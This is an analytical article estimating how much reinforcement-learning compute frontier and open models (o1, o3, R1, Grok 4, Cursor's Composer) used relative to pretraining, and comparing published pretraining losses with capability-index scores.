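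OpenAI's (2025) launch post supports this reading. It describes retracing the scaling path of the GPT models, "this time in RL", and adding an order of magnitude to both training compute and the reasoning the model does when it answers. If rollouts during RL became longer by the same factor, their length could account for the whole increase in training compute, without any increase in their number.

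Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures RL compute. If OpenAI counted FLOP and o3 has twice as many active parameters as o1, ten times the compute would cover only five times the tokens. If it counted GPU-hours and its software improved as the Allen Institute's did, a tenfold increase in GPU-hours could mean a much larger increase in training.

A month after the launch, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts gave a talk with a slide comparing pretraining and RL compute across models. According to a Chinese transcript of the talk, Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025; roughly, "AGI within nine years?"), Roberts said that GPT-4o was all pretraining, that o1 had some RL compute on top, that o3 had perhaps a little more, and that RL would dominate in some later model. Roberts called the slide schematic but right in direction, so the sizes in the drawing can't be used as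 data. The slide does suggest that RL was still the smaller part of o3's training. In June, Patel and AJ (2025) reprinted it in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* to show where the labs wanted to go, and wrote that the labs were generally spending little on RL compared with pretraining.

### From a multiple to an amount

Epoch AI did not put a number on o3, but with R1 as a stand-in for o1, the calculation is simple:

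RL compute of o3 ≈ RL compute of R1 × 10

Erdil's early estimate of 6e23 FLOP for R1 gives 6e24 for o3, while Epoch AI's figure of 1.5e23 for Llama-Nemotron Ultra gives 1.5e24. The ratio to pretraining compute also depends on how much o3's pretraining used, which is unknown. If it was 4e25 FLOP, about what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the ratio is 15% with Erdil's figure and just under 4% with Epoch AI's.

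Each input could be wrong by some factor. As an illustration, suppose o1's RL compute could be five times higher or lower than R1's, the tenfold multiple could be off by a factor of 1.3, and the pretraining figure could be off by a factor of 2. Because the inputs multiply, their errors add up as logarithms. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to square the logarithms, add them and take the square root:

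log 5 = 0.70, log 1.3 = 0.11, log 2 = 0.30

√(0.70² + 0.11² + 0.30²) = 0.77

10^0.77 ≈ 6

The 15% estimate is therefore uncertain by about a factor of 6 either way, which gives a range of roughly 2.5% to 90% of pretraining compute. OpenAI could increase RL fortyfold before it matched pretraining if the true figure is 2.5%, but the two are already practically equal if it is 90%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from using R1 as a stand-in for o1. Knowing OpenAI's exact pretraining compute would only reduce the combined factor from 5.9 to 5.1.

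Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in R1's own compute. An estimate based on DeepSeek's training steps gives about 1e22 FLOP for R1-Zero, a sixtieth of Erdil's figure.

| Starting figure | RL compute for o3 | Ratio to 4e25 FLOP | Range with a factor of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, early estimate: 6e23 FLOP | 6e24 FLOP | 15% | 2.5% to 90% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra: 1.5e23 FLOP | 1.5e24 FLOP | 3.8% | 0.6% to 23% |
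| R1-Zero, from training steps: 1e22 FLOP | 1e23 FLOP | 0.25% | 0.04% to 1.5% |

The two ranges that start from R1-Zero don't overlap, although they use the same method and describe the same model. Each range accounts only for the sources of error included in its calculation.

R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours is the safest starting point because DeepSeek disclosed the number. Ten times as much is about 1 million GPU-hours. Pretraining with 4e25 FLOP takes about 28 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, so the ratio of RL to pretraining GPU-hours is 3.6%, with a range of 0.6% to 22% if we apply the same factor of 6 either way.

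Epoch AI gave reasons why o1 might have needed more or less RL compute than R1. o1 costs much more to run, so it is probably the larger model, and each RL token would take more compute. DeepSeek also has fewer chips than OpenAI and so had more reason to be efficient. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have learned to train them with less compute. On balance, these points suggest that o1 used more RL compute than R1, possibly more than five times as much.

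The starting ratio of RL to pretraining compute has only a modest effect on forecasts of when the two will be equal. Suppose RL compute grows tenfold every four months, as it seemed to between o1 and o3, while pretraining compute stays the same. A ratio of 15% then reaches 1 in a little over three months and a ratio of 0.25% in about ten and a half, so a sixtyfold error moves the date by only seven months. Epoch AI's forecast that RL might catch up within about a year is therefore not very sensitive to errors in R1's compute. It is much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate, which comes from a single pair of models.

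### Amodei's remark about money

In January 2025, between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave what seemed to be a dollar estimate in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that the amount spent on RL was "small for all players", and that $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough to get huge gains. He added that companies were now working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

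Epoch AI was unsure whether $0.1 million and $1 million were estimates of RL spending on particular models or just hypothetical amounts. The rest of Amodei's essay makes it more likely that they were hypothetical. Earlier in it, he explains scaling laws with an obviously invented example, in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. The RL amounts are also round numbers a factor of ten apart. When Amodei discusses the cost of a real model, he names it. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" and declines to be more exact.

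Amodei also had direct knowledge only of Anthropic's spending. For other companies, "small for all players" was presumably a guess, though an informed one.

Amodei's guess was good for DeepSeek. R1-Zero cost about $202,000 and the whole R1 project $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, both between his two amounts. He had written that producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap, and that R1 and o1 appeared to be at a similar scale. The comparison with o1 somewhat supports using R1 as a stand-in, though it is still a competitor's impression.

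Amodei's remark is more useful as an upper limit on RL compute. Epoch AI took it to mean that RL for the models of the time cost well below hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek paid about $6 million for V3's 3e24 FLOP, and at that rate $200 million buys 1e26 FLOP. But this conversion assumes that a dollar buys as many FLOP in RL as in pretraining. R1-Zero's RL training cost $202,000 for about 1e22 FLOP, and at that rate $200 million buys only 1e25. So the remark may imply a limit about ten times lower than Epoch AI's.

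Amodei's essay argued for keeping export controls on AI chips despite DeepSeek's success. Cheap RL helped his argument because it explained how several companies could match o1 at the same time.

### Grok 4 and "pretraining scale"

In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a bar chart of training compute. The chart showed equal amounts of pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and Grok 4's RL compute appeared to be about level with its pretraining compute. In the launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI wrote that it had used Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster, to run RL "at pretraining scale". It also said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times more compute-efficient, and that the run had used over ten times more compute than any before it. The post gave no total in FLOP or GPU-hours.

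Several different tenfold claims circulated after Grok 4's launch. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 had used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. According to R&D World, Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, for a total of "100 times more training than Grok 2". xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba said that Grok 4 had used ten times more RL compute than any rival model.

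If the chart is right, Musk's figure can't describe total compute. Grok 3 and Grok 4 had the same pretraining compute, P. Grok 4's RL used about as much compute as its pretraining, for a total of 2P, and Grok 3's RL used a tenth of that, for a total of 1.1P. Total compute therefore grew by a factor of 1.8. For it to have grown tenfold, Grok 4's RL would have had to use about ten times as much compute as its pretraining. Musk probably multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining, from Grok 2 to Grok 3, by a tenfold increase in RL, from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A news report, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, similarly said that training Grok 4 took over ten times as much processing power as training the previous version, but on the chart's figures that is true only of the RL.

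Ba's comparison is impossible to check. Rival companies had not published their RL compute, so Ba must have been relying on estimates too.

The more serious doubt is whether the bars show FLOP or GPU-hours. "Pretraining scale" in the launch post could even mean only that RL ran on as many chips as pretraining did. If the bars show GPU-hours, and pretraining ran at 40% utilisation and RL at the 5% to 20% that Denain and Wu assume, then equal GPU-hours mean RL used 13% to 50% as much FLOP as pretraining. With a utilisation gap as large as R1-Zero's, the figure would be about 8%.

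Training time gives a rough check. Suppose Grok 3's pretraining took 3e26 FLOP, a loose guess based on xAI's claim that it used ten times as much compute as Grok 2. The table shows how long 200,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, would need to perform that many operations.

| Utilisation | Days to reach 3e26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 40% | 43 |
| 20% | 87 |
| 10% | 174 |

Grok 3 came out in February 2025, less than five months before Grok 4. Matching pretraining in GPU-hours would have taken xAI's whole cluster about six weeks. Matching it in FLOP would have taken the whole cluster the entire period between the two releases, at a utilisation of at least 12%. Denain and Wu consider that utilisation possible, but R1-Zero's training seems to have reached only about 3% of its chips' 16-bit peak, and xAI also needed GPUs for experiments. GPU-hours seem the more likely unit, unless xAI's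 RL was unusually efficient or Grok 3's pretraining was smaller than 3e26 FLOP.

The tenfold increase in RL compute that xAI reported could already include the sixfold efficiency gain, in which case the actual increase in computation was less than twofold. This is probably not what xAI meant, because it listed the two separately.

Commentators generally accepted that xAI had used an exceptionally large amount of RL compute on Grok 4. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review from the same month, called the amount of post-training compute "ludicrous" and doubted that the model was as good in practice as its benchmark scores implied. Disappointing performance wouldn't be evidence against xAI's compute claim, because a developer can use a lot of RL compute and gain little from it.

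### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents and trains its own coding models, called Composer. It has been more explicit about RL than the larger companies above. In February 2026, it reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining that model.

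This also implies that Composer 1's RL came to roughly 5% of pretraining, if Composer 1.5's post-training was nearly all RL and only slightly exceeded pretraining. That is close to the 5.3% in GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for R1. Cursor did not name the base model or give either amount in FLOP, so we cannot calculate the size of the RL run from the ratio.

More is known about the next model, Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that it started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture of experts from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1.04 trillion parameters and 32 billion active. Cursor's original announcement in March didn't mention Kimi, but users worked it out. Cursor's Lee Robinson then said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base and the rest went into Cursor's own training, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor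 launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's compute to Cursor's "additional training and RL". BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that divides the other 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, the two stages of Moonshot's work. Cursor therefore used about 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base model, compared with about 3 times for Composer 2.

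These are not RL-to-pretraining ratios, because Cursor also continued the pretraining. For Composer 2, it trained Kimi K2.5 further on mostly code, extended it to longer texts and fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks before RL began. Moonshot also described Cursor's contribution as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Composer 1.5 is probably a cleaner case. Cursor later wrote that Composer 1.5 scaled up RL and that Composer 2 "then added continued pretraining", which suggests that Composer 1.5 had none.

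The size of the base helps to separate the two kinds of training. Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2's pretraining:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0e24 FLOP

If that is 7.5% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, the total is 4e25 FLOP, of which Cursor's share is 3.4e25. The pseudonymous commentator elie (2026) calculated in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* that the same budget could have pretrained a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens, which is 6.7e25 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within a factor of two.

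Continued pretraining can't easily account for most of Cursor's share. Even if Cursor had used as many tokens for it as Moonshot used for the whole of Kimi K2, that would be only another 7.5% of the total. All pretraining would then make up 22.5%, and RL plus the brief fine-tuning would make up 77.5%, or 3.4 times as much. The same calculation for Composer 2 gives a ratio of 1.7. If Cursor's percentages are shares of FLOP, both models used more compute for RL than for pretraining.

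### How a given base makes a high ratio possible

A ratio above 1 does not require an RL run on the scale of the largest training runs. Moonshot had already pretrained Kimi K2.5, using about 6e24 FLOP for both stages, which is low by frontier standards. An RL run only slightly larger than that would push the ratio above 1, with about a seventh of the compute Meta used to pretrain its 405-billion-parameter model.

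The same amount of RL gives a much lower ratio of RL to pretraining compute when the base model is larger. Cursor's 3.4e25 FLOP for Composer 2.5 is 5.7 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, but only 85% of the 4e25 assumed above for o3's pretraining and 11% of the 3e26 assumed for Grok 3's. A developer that pretrains its own frontier model has to divide its compute between pretraining and RL, whereas Cursor started from a model another company had pretrained and could put almost all its compute into improving one skill. This partly explains Cursor's high ratio, and Google or OpenAI could use several times as much RL compute as Cursor and still have a lower one.

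### A check on Cursor's percentages

Cursor's percentages imply surprisingly large numbers of tokens. Under the 8N rule, RL matches pretraining when it processes three quarters as many tokens, whatever the size of the model, because the number of parameters cancels out. If all of Cursor's 3.4e25 FLOP went into RL:

3.4e25 ÷ (8 × 32 billion) = 133 trillion tokens

That is more than eight times the tokens in Kimi K2's pretraining. At 200,000 tokens per rollout, it comes to about 660 million rollouts. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice. If it followed the same rule for Composer 2.5 and made 16 attempts at each prompt, it would have needed about 40 million different prompts. By comparison, Reflection kept about one million tasks for Beam.

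Cursor did create tasks on a large scale, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. But 40 million prompts still seems too many, so something in the calculation is probably wrong.

Attention could explain much of the difference. Kimi K2.5 uses the same arithmetic-heavy type of attention as DeepSeek-V3, and Cursor reports that rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At that length, attention may take several times as many operations as multiplying by the model's parameters, so the same number of FLOP would process far fewer tokens. RL would still have used more FLOP than pretraining.

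The other explanation is that Cursor's percentages measure chip time or cost. If RL did a twelfth as much arithmetic per GPU-hour as pretraining, as it did for R1-Zero, the FLOP ratio for Composer 2.5 would be about 0.5 instead of 5.7. The token count would fall to 11 trillion and the number of prompts to about 3.5 million, which is easier to believe. But Cursor had good reason to count in FLOP, because anyone can calculate Kimi K2's pretraining FLOP from the model's size and token count.

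A FLOP in RL and a FLOP in pretraining can also take different amounts of time on the same chip, because the number formats differ. During RL, Cursor ran the forward pass through Composer 2's experts, which hold most of its parameters, in a 4-bit format. Operations in that format take less time than in the 8-bit format Cursor used for the backward pass and for continued pretraining.

For Composer 2.5, these readings give a FLOP ratio from about 0.5 to more than 5. Even the low end, or 50%, is far above the 0.3% from R1-Zero's training steps and the 0.4% for Olmo 3. So RL grew enormously relative to pretraining at Cursor, whichever unit the company used. In GPU-hours or cost, the ratio was almost certainly above 1.

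### Statements about later models

In its post on Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI within SpaceX, using ten times more total compute. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* put the increase in compute at ten to twenty times over previous Cursor models, and the model's size on par with Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) described the newly released Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two companies could build together.

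When Cursor trains its own base model, its compute budget must also cover pretraining. If the total were ten times that of Composer 2.5, or about 4e26 FLOP, the companies would need to use 3.4e26 FLOP for additional training and RL to keep their share at 85%. That is ten times what Cursor used for them in Composer 2.5. In a projection for a future Composer 3, elie assumed instead that pretraining would take half the budget. If the other half all went to RL, the ratio of RL to pretraining would fall to 1 even though the amount of RL would rise about sixfold.

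Some statements from 2026 cover only the order of training stages or the direction of research. Musk, in *Grok foundation model V9-Medium (1.5T) has finished training*, wrote that the base model had received supplementary training with a lot of Cursor data, that fine-tuning was under way, and that RL would begin in a few days. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki discussed extending RL to longer tasks and to areas where answers are harder to check. Longer tasks imply more compute per rollout, but the interview gives no basis for a ratio. Musk's post is more useful for estimation because it gives an approximate start date for RL. The number of days from that date to the model's release, multiplied by 24 and by the number of GPUs available, gives an upper limit on the GPU-hours of RL before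 release.

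## Pretraining loss set against capability

Outsiders can also study RL through its results. If two models share a base model, or have bases that predict text equally well, any difference in ability between them must come from something other than better pretraining. Until November 2026, this comparison relied on guesses about which models shared a base, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since published the pretraining losses of their main models.

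### Two kinds of score

To calculate pretraining loss, a developer runs the base model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model receives the first three words and predicts the fourth. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that word is 0.69; at 5%, it is 3.0.

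A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40.5% for each correct token, and a loss of 0.876 to 41.6%. This small difference compounds because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. The model with the lower loss gives a 1,000-token file a probability more than a trillion times higher.

Pretraining loss measures only the base model, so later RL can't change it, whereas a capability index scores the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. The spacing of an index's scale depends on the statistical model behind it, so a 10-point gain near the bottom may not be the same improvement as a 10-point gain near the top.

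### Guessing which models share a base

Before the losses came out, one clue to a model's pretraining was its knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has little information about events. OpenAI's documentation listed October 2023 for both GPT-4o and o1, which suggested they shared the same pretraining. It listed mid-2024 for o3 and September 2024 for GPT-5. The later dates could mean a new base model, or the old one with further training on recent text.

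Models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, almost certainly have different bases, because a developer can't easily change the tokenizer after pretraining. A shared tokenizer is weaker evidence of a shared base. GPT-4.5 had the same tokenizer as GPT-4o but was a separate, much larger model.

Price and speed give only a poor indication of the number of active parameters. At launch o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, six times as much as GPT-4o, which made it look like a larger model. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% and said the model was the same. Speed depends on the model's size, but also on the chips and on how many requests the developer runs together.

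METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a graph of AECI scores that included some unnamed, unreleased Anthropic models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and guessed that each matching pair was two checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The scores within the pairs differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points. A matching date is weak evidence, but if the guess is right, pretraining accounts for none of the difference.

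The most prominent claim about a shared base came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that OpenAI had used GPT-4o's base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains had come from post-training and RL alone. They thought Google, by contrast, had gained a lot from larger pretraining. They estimated that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining.

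### The published losses

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* showing the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures loss on a held-out part of its own code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better.

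Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by disclosing Anthropic's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it misses the gains from RL. His evidence was a set of models with similar losses and very different AECI scores. The figures below come from an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (roughly, "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three powerful internal models").

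| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no difference in loss, and o3 scored 22 points above it with a difference of 0.002. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining and came out over the same period, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. If the lower loss explains all 10 points, a difference of 0.002 explains about 0.7 points, and the other 21 or so points of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from something else. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported Kaplan's point that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3,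 the more capable model.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an update to it, usually called "Claude 3.6", in October 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The score rose by 10.5 points over those eight months, and 7.6 of those points came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with an extended reasoning mode.

Something similar happened in 2026. Fable 5.1, two months newer than Fable 5, scored 4.7 points higher with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 then lowered the loss by another 0.011 and added 4.8 points. Even if the lower loss produced all of those 4.8 points, a drop of 0.002 would, at the same rate, account for less than one of the 4.7 points gained by Fable 5.1.

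The chart also includes unreleased Anthropic models. One from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released, had a higher AECI (177.4) despite a worse loss (0.243). Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237, almost the same as the August model's, and an AECI of 179.4. The August model may have been an earlier checkpoint of Fable 5.2 with less post-training, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

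The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this is why Kaplan compares only the shapes of the curves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 doesn't mean that it predicted text three times better than GPT-4o, since the unit alone can make that much difference. If a token averages 3.3 characters, a loss of 0.904 per token is 0.27 per character. Microsoft avoided the problem for one model by measuring its MAI-2 base on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokenizer, and got a loss of 0.819.

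### Testing the claim about GPT-4o's base

The loss data for o1 fit Kourabi and Patel's claim as closely as they could. The model has the same knowledge cutoff as GPT-4o and the same loss to three decimal places. If the two models share a base, they have the same number of active parameters, and the sixfold price difference came from something else, such as longer rollouts, scarce chips or a higher profit margin. That weakens the price-based argument that o1 was larger than R1 and therefore needed more compute per RL token.

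o3's slightly lower loss and later cutoff suggest that it uses GPT-4o's base with some continued pretraining, but a newly trained base of the same quality would produce the same loss and cutoff. Nearly equal losses don't prove that models share a base. GPT-4 (0.91) and GPT-4o (0.904) also had similar losses, and they were certainly different models, with different tokenizers.

The GPT-5 series is less certain. OpenAI's chart still places GPT-5.2, from December 2025, close to GPT-4, so Kourabi and Patel were right that pretraining had contributed little to OpenAI's progress. But GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is nearly a year later than GPT-4o's, so OpenAI must have at least trained the old base further.

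Which of these happened affects the RL-to-pretraining ratio, because its denominator is pretraining compute. Loss measures how good a base model is, and better algorithms or data can produce the same loss with much less compute. If OpenAI pretrained a new base for GPT-5 with less compute and it only matched the old one, the loss would look flat even though pretraining compute had fallen.

### What the gain after pretraining includes

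The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 reflects everything OpenAI did after pretraining, and RL was only one part of that. Some of the gain may have come from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Some of the gain in later models may have come from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's text. Distillation can raise scores a great deal without any RL on the model itself, as DeepSeek found when it fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples from the R1 project.

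The finished models also use different amounts of computation on each answer. GPT-4o normally answers at once, while o1 may first write thousands of tokens of reasoning. RL taught o1 to use those tokens well, but its score also depends on the tokens themselves, and generating them takes computation each time the model runs. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, because reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without changing its loss.

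Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more computation per answer and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. It found that capabilities accelerated around then, but not in an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five submissions and no tools. Recent RL has not focused on those conditions. The size of the gain therefore also depends on how closely the benchmarks resemble the RL tasks.

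Testing conditions can also shift the scores. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration, but tested the versions of OpenAI's models available to customers. This matters for comparisons between the companies, but less for comparing o1 with GPT-4o.

The gains from RL and pretraining also don't simply add together. Pachocki describes post-training as a way to draw out abilities that the base model already has, and says that GPT-4 was the model that could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. The same RL on GPT-3.5's base might have produced a far smaller gain. So although o1 improved on GPT-4o without better pretraining, the size of the improvement still depended on the pretraining.

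None of this gives an absolute figure for RL compute. According to OpenAI's launch chart, o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 6.5 points higher, but this could be true whether o1 used 1e22 or 1e24 FLOP.

Open models allow a more systematic version of the comparison, because anyone can download the base and measure its loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its base, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. If two models' bases have equal loss, the formula predicts that a model released a year later will score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall,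 so about half of that pace (52%, interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on better bases.

Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily carries over to closed models, and the pairs above suggest that closed models improved faster at constant loss, at least early on. The Sonnet models gained 10.5 AECI points in eight months at constant loss, or nearly 16 a year. Most open models in Ivanov's sample came out after that first jump, and many were probably trained on stronger models' outputs, so 52% is not an estimate of RL's share of progress even for open models.

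### The faster fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. An unreleased internal model has a loss of 0.732, but METR left it out of the fit.

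The multiple depends on how one fits the trend. METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on the gap between OpenAI's losses and its capability scores. The steep part of the trend also covers less than a year.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) explains it more specifically, writing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of research into a single model, known as Spud, in about March 2026. In gw's account, OpenAI by then also had far more compute than its last successful pretraining run had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. Outside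 estimates put the largest runs at three or four months each, which would just fit into the five or six months gw allows between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The chart partly supports gw's story. GPT-5.5's base is only about level with GPT-4.5's, so most of the 2026 fall in loss came with the models after GPT-5.5. But the losses don't show how much of that fall came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, similarly considers larger training runs a likely factor and cites Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining in particular. Anthropic credited human research and gave no details. It later said that most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP, which makes better algorithms a more likely explanation for its curve than enormous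 runs.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI measures loss on code, and developers have been training newer models on more code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on text in general. Ivanov's results count somewhat against this. Across the 19 open models, losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly, and the main result was about the same with each. But Ivanov used several public sources rather than a single private codebase like OpenAI's.

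A change of tokenizer may distort the earlier part of the curve. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If its tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.861 in GPT-4's tokens, a clear improvement on 0.91. OpenAI may already have corrected for this. If it didn't, its progress before 2026 was faster than the chart shows, and the acceleration was smaller. The change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, which all use the same tokenizer.

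Anthropic's acceleration is much weaker. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November it had an internal model at 0.225, a fall of 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. The acceleration is smaller if only released models are counted, because the best of them, Fable 5.2, has only reached 0.237. According to Techkoll, METR also finds a faster but less distinct fall at Anthropic, and thinks the contrast is partly because OpenAI's loss was so flat before 2026.

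### Why the capability indices didn't jump

OpenAI's scores rose less in 2026 than they would have at GPT-4.5's rate of 10 AECI points for a 0.028 drop in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, which at that rate would add 50 points even without any improvement in RL. The actual gain was 27.4 points, from 149 to 176.4. So the rate doesn't hold in general. GPT-4.5 probably owed some of its 10 points to better post-training, or else a given drop in loss now adds fewer points. Either way, the estimate that 21 of o3's 22 points came from outside pretraining still stands, because at a lower rate, pretraining would account for even less of the gain.

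Techkoll reports a possible explanation that three METR researchers offer as a hypothesis. Models differ in the quality of their pretrained base and in how well they use additional output tokens, and both affect benchmark scores. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens while its loss was flat, and more from better bases in 2026. If the hypothesis is right, a capability index can rise steadily even when the source of progress shifts substantially between pretraining and RL.

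The indices do show breaks at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) separates the ECI trend by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. It suggests that both breaks mark the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The loss data support this for OpenAI, whose base models barely improved as its progress sped up. The evidence is less clear for Anthropic, because its loss was also falling, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, so better base models could explain part of its acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain at constant loss also suggests that Anthropic was already benefiting from RL by February 2025.

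### How renewed pretraining changes the ratio

While a developer keeps the same base model, pretraining compute is fixed, so more RL raises the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. When the developer switches to a new base, the ratio has to be calculated again. RL also has to start over, because the earlier RL trained weights that are no longer used, although the new model can learn from the old one's outputs. The following figures are invented.

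| Model | Pretraining FLOP | RL FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning model | 2e25 | 2e24 | 10% |
| Second, on the same base | 2e25 | 2e25 | 100% |
| Third, on a new base | 2e26 | 4e25 | 20% |
| Fourth, on the new base | 2e26 | 1.6e26 | 80% |

RL compute doubles from the second model to the third, but the ratio falls from 100% to 20%. Someone who saw only the ratio might wrongly conclude that the developer was losing interest in RL. Extrapolating from the first two models would be just as misleading, since it would give a ratio of 1,000% for the third.

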